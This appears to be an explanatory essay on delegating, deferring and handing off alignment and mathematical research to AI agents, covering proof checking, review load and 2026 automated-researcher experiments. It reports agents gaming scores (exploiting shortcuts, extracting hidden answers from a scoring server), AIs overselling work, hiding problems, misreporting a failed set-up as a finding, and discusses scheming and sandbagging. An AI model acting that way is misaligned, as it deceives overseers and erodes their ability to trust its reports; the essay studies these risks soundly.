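# Trusting Advanced AI with Hard Scientific and Strategic Research

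## What does it mean to delegate research to AI?

AI research agents are large language models with tools for writing code, running experiments and reading the results. They now do much of the daily work at the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Some agents work on alignment research, the search for ways to make an AI pursue what its developers or users intend, and many people in AI safety hope that agents will eventually do most of it. The usual reason, given in Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is that working out how to safely build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) may take a huge amount of research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

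### From delegation to handoff

People delegate research to an AI when they give it a task and still judge the result. They defer to an AI when they act on its conclusion without being able to check it. Handoff happens when AIs take over nearly all safety research, the building of successor AIs, and the strategic decisions about both. These are steps on one scale, and they differ in who fills three roles.

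| Step | Who chooses the question? | Who does the work? | Who judges the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | People | AI, with people correcting its course | People |
| Deference | People, as a rule | AI | AI; people decide only whether to trust it |
| Handoff | AI, within broad limits that people set | AI | AI |

OpenAI's account of its own practice in 2026 describes delegation in which people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the AI agents wrote was high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months needed at least one human intervention.

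People can hand an AI the research work and the judging of that work separately. Carlsmith imagines a fully automated research process that people watch as it runs and interrupt only when they find a problem. The AI does all the work, but this still counts as delegation as long as the people watching can tell good work from bad. Conversely, a researcher who approves more experiments than anyone could read is deferring to the AI, whatever their job title.

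*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a laboratory might drift from one condition to the other. Early on, AI agents try to improve scores on measures that people have chosen, build test environments and monitor the outputs of other models. People set the direction and put together the overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely the next AI is to be safe. Later, the agents invent the measures and the research approaches, and they write more and more of the safety assessment, using concepts that people may not know. The human researchers come to resemble a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders. Whether they are still delegating depends on how well they can follow the reports.

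People can also defer to AIs on some tasks and not others. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that deference on particular tasks will become important well before anyone defers on everything. For instance, AIs might run the alignment research while people keep making the strategic choices until later AIs are fit to make them. Redwood Research uses "full deference" for what others call handoff. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more narrowly, for the moment when people no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of alignment research. A company could hand off its alignment research in this sense and still decide for itself whether to build another model.

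### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-check tasks

How far along the scale it is reasonable to go depends a good deal on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy, using a distinction the alignment researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness is not necessarily a problem. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses without trouble.

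A hard-to-check task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically unreliable. A bigger panel of reviewers would help if their errors were random, because the errors would tend to cancel, but reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Belief in it was widespread until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced physicists to give it up. The delay did little harm in physics, but in alignment, the event that exposes a mistaken belief might be the release of a dangerous system.

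Proving a theorem is a crisp task because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. If the AI writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every line. People can choose a theorem, leave all the work of proving it to the AI, and still judge the proof without having to trust the AI much. The main fuzzy part is deciding which theorems are worth proving.

Finding out whether a new model is deceptive is harder to classify. An agent can write tests, run them by the thousand and report the scores, and each of these steps looks crisp. But researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. It is hard to check whether good results on these stand-ins mean that the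 model will be honest in use. The steps that look mechanical also require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent looking for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret the model's response and how to present what it found.

The decision whether to train the next model is hard to check from beginning to end. A company has to weigh the overall safety assessment against the good the new model might do, and against its lead time, meaning how long it can slow down before a rival overtakes it. No experiment can show beforehand whether the decision is right, and the outcome may not show it afterwards, since a reckless decision can turn out well. OpenAI faced a related decision in July 2026, after an incident with its own agents. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it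 meant to deploy for two weeks while it tightened security.

Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research resembles the theorem and how much resembles the decision about the next model. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" work is judged only by whether some measurement improved. "Normal science" covers experiments and mathematics, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, can't be settled by experiment or proof, so people have to think the matter through, and their record of doing so is much weaker. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and is fairly hopeful that AIs can do it safely and then help with the conceptual research that remains. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because even an ordinary alignment experiment ends in an inference from a stand-in to the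 thing itself. Both can be right about the deception task, since most of the labour is normal science but the conclusion a company would act on is not.

### Lack of ability and lack of alignment

An AI can fail the person who relies on it because it lacks the ability to do the task, or because it is not trying to do what the person asked. The second is a failure of alignment, which is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers or users intend. In the earlier deception task, an agent of limited ability might design a test that measures politeness instead, and report in good faith that the model is honest. A more capable but poorly aligned agent might notice the flaw and omit it to make the report look better, so the person would read the same report in both cases.

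However, the two problems need different remedies. More training or better tools may fix a lack of ability, but they may only help an AI that is not really trying to make its work look better. People can sometimes tell the two problems apart by comparing an agent's work on equally difficult tasks. If it is careful where people check and careless where they do not, a lack of ability is not the explanation. This comparison is mostly impossible on hard-to-check tasks, because someone must be able to recognise the careless work.

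Failures of alignment can be mundane. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AIs that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, or stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience and gives no rate, but it concerns the kind of work people would most like to delegate. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and value alignment is whether it keeps to good principles when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or the situation is unfamiliar. Goal alignment may be nearly enough for proving a theorem, but advising on whether to train the next model also requires value alignment, because no instruction could list in advance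 everything that bears on the decision.

Scheming is more serious. An AI schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues use the word in this broad sense, while some earlier writers reserved it for AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. An agent that pads a weak report is scheming only if the padding serves a hidden objective. A scheming agent might sabotage the research it produces, or it might hold back good work it could do, which researchers call sandbagging.

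Redwood Research estimates that the most worrying of these failures depends on who is developing the AI. By default, somewhat more of the risk comes from people deferring to AIs that aren't scheming but also aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. For a developer that tries hard to reduce risk and has months of lead time, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. These estimates aren't based on data, but the reasoning is plausible, because careful work should find and fix many ordinary faults, while a scheming AI would be trying to avoid detection.

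### The plan to use AI for alignment research

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed the idea on 29 March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", an essay on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In start-ups, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike argued that researchers could build a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to help align its more capable successors, rather than having to solve alignment for every future AI. His argument relied on the observation that people often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with one. That advantage is most in doubt for tasks that are hard to check. Leike also cautioned that a system that speeds up alignment research may be very close to one that speeds up AI progress in general by even more.

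OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme the following year, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems and 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Its goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments on alignment. OpenAI would then run the agent on vast amounts of computing power and align stronger systems step by step. The team meant to train the agent partly through scalable oversight, methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. It also meant to study generalisation, or how far training on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they cannot. To test the whole procedure, it would deliberately train misaligned models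 and see whether its methods caught them. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike from the same month as the announcement, introduces the plan as building one trustworthy researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. That puts the plan's later stages well towards the handoff end of the scale.

By 2026 OpenAI had widened its target from an alignment researcher to an "automated AI researcher" that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. It hopes to have this system by March 2028. The company therefore expects one system to do both of the things that Leike worried about separating. OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2028 system could also set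 its own research questions, so people would begin to delegate the choice of question as well as the work.

Pachocki plans to build this researcher, work with it repeatedly on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to stay involved in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to complete this plan safely, and says it will slow or stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable.

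In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, describes the aim as a model that is as good at alignment research as the people who do it now, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. By then, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models did in tests. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it falls within their own expertise, so giving research to one would still count as delegation.

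The same essay acknowledges little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. Leike did not think this had to delay automation, because several areas of alignment research have measurable scores and decisions that depend on taste take up only a very small fraction of the researchers' time. But time is a poor measure of importance here. Deciding whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough might take an afternoon, and the value of months of experiments could depend on that decision.

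Anthropic has since tried the approach. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents working on a problem with a single objective score, and concludes that human oversight remains essential. In August, Anthropic wrote that automating alignment post-training, the part of a model's later training meant to make it behave as intended, could become practical in the near term, and that it would study this further on production-grade models. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in several fields, including AI. Because such automation could outpace governance and safety measures, the company has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development or explain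 why it decided not to.

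## When can a result be trusted without trusting the AI that produced it?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take years of computing, but anyone who has the factors can multiply them in a moment. If an AI supplies the factors, its honesty and reasoning hardly matter, because multiplying them shows whether they are correct.

In July 2026 an AI produced an answer of this kind to a famous question in algebra. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move the points of a space. If a number called the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. As Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false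 thanx'* recounts, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in a casual social media post, having found it with the company's model Claude Fable. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the three points by hand. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification extremely quick, but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of the map's degree in three variables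 has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example in the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The calculation shows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, but not why. Tao later explained that, roughly, a cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, and the map sends all three factorizations to the same cubic.

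### How good does a check have to be?

Most checks are less reliable than multiplication. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong, and a checker accepts all the right ones. People will then rely on those 700 plus any wrong answers the checker fails to catch.

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
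|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 15 | about 2% |
| 30% | 700 | 210 | about 23% |

A better AI only partly makes up for a poor checker. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the checker still caught only 30% of the errors, about 7% of accepted answers would be wrong, more than three times the error rate of the weaker AI with the good checker.

However, these percentages are averages over problems the AI can often solve. On a problem beyond its ability, every answer is wrong, so anything the checker accepts is a mistake. A checker that catches 95% of wrong answers would pass at least one of twenty independent attempts about 64% of the time. People who work on open problems with AI can run many attempts and keep whatever passes, so they need a checker that misses almost no wrong answers, and in mathematics they can come close to having one.

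### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its outer layers translate the text, fill in routine steps and pass the result to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The kernel should reject an invalid proof even though the outer layers may contain bugs and the AI may have written the proof for bad reasons.

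Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof. An author can add new ones, and a single false axiom can make any statement provable. Lean cannot test whether an added axiom is consistent with the others, so people have to check. One command lists every axiom a proof depends on. Normally there are only three, all standard in Lean's logic, and a gap the author left in the proof appears as an extra one.

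The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. Rute (2025) opened a discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, that gives a reason for this caution. Another participant recalled that some published proofs from an AI prover had passed only because of a software bug. Printing the axioms would have revealed the problem. The participant also listed an error in Lean's kernel, which the developers have since fixed.

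For high-stakes cases, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again, and checks that the proven theorem matches the one in the file. People still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. They also have to check that the statement in the file expresses the theorem they intended.

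No program can do that last part for them. For example, a definition might accidentally describe something that doesn't exist, which would make any theorem about all such things true but worthless. Timothy Chow pointed out in the discussion that Rute started that the danger is smaller for a well-known conjecture than for a lemma in a preprint, where an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether the formal and written versions match.

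### What Lean checked in two results from late 2026

In November 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means two large n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do substantially better. The method taught in schools takes about n^3. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

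The paper is 111 pages long, but the statement that Lean checked is short. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found it clear. The statement defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate such programs can achieve. Someone who is satisfied with these definitions doesn't have to follow the proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof's 257,771 lines of code, in which two separately written checkers accepted the proof using only the standard axioms. The second checker guards against a bug in the official kernel.

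The paper also contains claims that Lean did not check. Its main theorem allows division, which the formal version leaves out, and gives a lower limit on the number of multiplications and divisions needed for every table size. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite number systems. The limits for particular table sizes rest on the written argument alone. Maier gives a good reason to keep checked and unchecked claims apart: in October OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts from the same collection, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error.

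People have also checked half of the result in a more traditional way. OpenAI released the faster method in early October. Within two months, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and other mathematicians had extended the method to more number systems. Shpilka (2026) reworked it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

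Outside researchers then noticed that the November paper had a consequence for a different problem, how large a circuit must be to tell whether a list contains repeats. OpenAI had given only a prose argument for the step connecting the two. Go Check Yourself proved that step in Lean, and also proved that circuits of this kind exist, which rules out the possibility that the theorem is true only because there are no such circuits.

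The gap between the paper and the formal proof is wider for the exotic spheres. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, meaning without corners or sudden changes of direction going either way between the two. An exotic sphere is a space that can be matched continuously but not smoothly, so a single example refutes the conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that one exists.

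GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof and the lead paper use different mathematical quantities to tell the exotic sphere from the ordinary one. The six papers also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the formal theorem does not cover. Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the lead paper's method, was delighted to see it used, but joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof it might be nonsense. If that method failed, the conjecture would still be false, because the formal proof doesn't depend on it.

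### When people have to read the proof

Human experts can check AI results that come without a formal proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, and OpenAI describes a construction that beats this limit for infinitely many values of n. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, shortened it and wrote a commentary. Readers who can't follow the proof are relying on these mathematicians rather than the model.

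Expert readers can notice things that a proof checker isn't built to detect. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, one mathematician said that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them. The proof was still correct, but judging its originality required someone who knew the field.

Nine experts per theorem is a lot, though, especially now that AI has made theorems cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. At that price, checking a proof by reading it can easily cost more than finding it, when checking is usually the cheaper step. To address this, OpenAI had the model also write a Lean proof of each result.

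Mathematicians have also found another remedy, proving the result again more simply. In October OpenAI released a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros, a long-feared irregularity in number theory, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the contest that followed to find the simplest proof. One version, by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, is three pages long. Another mathematician, Bryce Kerr, generally doesn't read AI papers directly, but asks an AI for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details. AI helped with several of the simpler proofs, so they are not as independent as the work of two human teams might be. But a specialist can read a three-page proof closely, and then it matters little who or what wrote it.

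### Claims that events will test

Forecasters can soon check a weather forecast against the weather, even though they can't prove it in advance. When an AI model predicts a hurricane's path, within a few days they can compare the prediction with the path the storm took. Over a season, they can also see whether the model does better than their existing methods.

A forecaster who uses such a model can't verify today's forecast before acting on it, so they have to defer to the model. A good record can justify that deference. The record is informative because storms are frequent, their outcomes are clear within days, and the next storm will probably resemble earlier ones. Contests in which AIs forecast world events build a record in the same way.

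Other claims can only be tested late, or not at all. Suppose an AI concludes that a safety method will still work on a much more capable model. Nobody can test this until that model exists, and by then a company may already have relied on the conclusion. There may also be only one such test, which is too few to show whether the AI is usually right. Advice to delay a model may never be clearly tested, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. An AI's good record on hurricanes is little evidence that it is right about either question.

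### The burden of review

Checks also take time, and people under pressure tend to do them less carefully. The best evidence comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

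It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 to 44 a month, though the researchers' cautious estimate is that AI itself caused an increase of about 46%. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
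| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People reviewed more changes in total than before, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. By the end, about a third of the changes had no human review, and for these the company had moved from delegation towards deference.

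He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is encouraging and may mean that the AI reviewers caught most of what people used to catch. But reversals may be too crude a measure, since a change can make code harder to understand or maintain without anyone undoing it. The study covers one company with unusually good conditions, so the figures may not carry over to other companies.

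Surveys suggest that the strain is common. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported more and larger changes to review, along with fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They found AI review useful, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents also reported more submissions and said that low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers were a problem.

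The earlier calculation treated the checker's quality as fixed. If overwork reduced a reviewer's catch rate from 95% to 30%, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would rise from 2% to 23%, even though the AI was no worse than before. A company that adds agents without adding reviewers could therefore lower the quality of its results.

### Which research problems are suited to delegation?

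Being able to check a result matters most, because without that the other advantages of AI labour mostly produce more unchecked work. Problems are also easier to delegate if people can divide them into short sub-problems, because a mistake is easier to correct after an hour's work than after a month's. Current agents still often need correction on tasks that would take a person a day.

It also helps if the work can run in parallel. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent, but they are of little use if everything depends on one idea that nobody has had yet. Much theoretical work on the nature of intelligence is like this, since researchers don't understand the central problem well enough to split it up. Tasks don't have to be short to run in parallel. A team can build a hundred test environments at once, even if each takes weeks.

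Morrison's response to the exotic spheres has all three features. Morrison published a blueprint that breaks the unformalised proof into separate items and invited people to have their AIs work on any of them. Lean can check each item, and many agents can work at the same time. Morrison also asked mathematicians who know the subject to correct the blueprint, because deciding which pieces are needed takes more judgement than proving one of them.

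Dividing a problem creates a new risk, since small errors add up. If 2% of accepted steps are wrong and a conclusion needs ten of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly one in five, assuming the errors are independent. Lean avoids this by checking the final theorem and everything it depends on. An experimental project usually has no such final check, so someone has to judge whether the pieces support the conclusion.

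In alignment research, searching for situations in which a model misbehaves is a good task to delegate to AI agents. The agents can try thousands of situations separately, and when one finds a failure, people can confirm it by rerunning the test, much as anyone can check the three points in the Jacobian counterexample. A report that the agents found no failures is much harder to check, because rerunning the tests won't show whether the model is safe or the agents looked in the wrong places.

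## How well does AI do research today, and how reliable are its reports?

In trials from 2026, AI agents outperformed human researchers on problems where a computer could score every attempt. They did much worse on work that people had to judge. In both settings, some of their reports made the work look better than it was.

### Anthropic's experiment with nine agents

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of AI agents a problem that mirrors one of the hardest in alignment, which is how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. A small, weak model stands in for the people. It labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a way to train the stronger model so that it outperformed the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

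Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible result is the accuracy the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% using only the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A strong model that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

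The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Together the agents worked 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, where it proposed ideas, trained models and studied the results. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. They did best with only a little guidance. Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. It found that without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two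 human researchers had. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also held them back. Agents that chose their own steps would test an idea using little compute before running full training.

The comparison favours the agents because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Results on other data suggest that this doesn't explain all of their lead. The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human result. Another top method scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse on code.

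Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so we don't know how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' methods don't work at scale, but it fits the agents' broader tendency in the experiment to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

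### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents exploited some shortcuts that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the maths data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so the strong model could ignore its teacher and pick that answer. On the coding data, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, and some extracted hidden answers from the scoring server.

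Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them, and whenever they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on fresh data did not always help, because the most common answer tends to be right in new maths problems too, so a method that relied on it kept its high score.

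Wen and colleagues could understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. Leike's original plan relied on this advantage. If developers train agents only to get better outcomes, Wen and colleagues expect the agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify.

### Ten known faults

Anthropic's follow-up in August made the score harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults of AI models to fix. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small model and trying them out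 with about half an hour of training per attempt.

The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30%, while an ordinary average would give it 50%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would get zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model measurably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

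The agents knew which benchmarks they would be scored on but never saw the test questions. One further benchmark was secret, and the agents' instructions did not mention it. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. An automated monitor compared the paper with the code and blocked forbidden data.

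For each of the ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the secret benchmark. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced almost all the faults when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to test a model's behaviour. Methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of benchmarks was important.

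This is good evidence that agents can fix faults that people already know how to measure. It is little evidence about faults that have no benchmark, because the agents would have no measure to improve. The paper's title is more accurate than the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out the qualification "well-characterized" and adds "reliably". Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

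In a smaller trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 5 was selecting the training data to do well on this same audit, and the released model's much broader training may have prevented problems that the audit doesn't cover.

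### Why the best of 150 attempts looks too good

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

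But the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they could not improve them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods per fault. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. A researcher who saw those scores might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

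Making many attempts also inflates the agents' score, because every score is partly luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results. Suppose all 150 methods truly close 20% of the distance to a perfect score, but each measurement is typically off by about 3 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 150 scores will usually be around 28%, which is about 8 points too high, even though no method is better than the others.

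The same luck helps the human researchers much less. They supplied about four ideas per fault, and Chen and colleagues trained a model on each idea three times. If they averaged the three scores, the best of four equally good ideas would score only about 2 points too high. The agents would then appear to lead by 6 points even if there were no real difference. The size of this effect depends on how noisy the scores were.

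A large search can still find a method that really is better. Measuring the winner again, on a test that wasn't used to choose it, can show whether it is. The secret benchmark and the Petri audits do this, and they show that the agents' methods work. But they compare those methods with the original model, so they don't show how much better the agents were than the people.

Chen and colleagues also started agents from the human ideas in thirty runs, which did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that agents working on a well-defined fault may not need an experienced researcher to choose a direction for them. Every run still began with a review of the published literature, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach from a single earlier paper.

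### Work without a score to aim for

Most research has no benchmarks. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

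Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean the work was nearly good enough. The models may have earned their points on the easier parts of each task. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report would have been misled about the models and would have had little reason to suspect the set-up.

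*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a researcher who must decide when a draft is finished.

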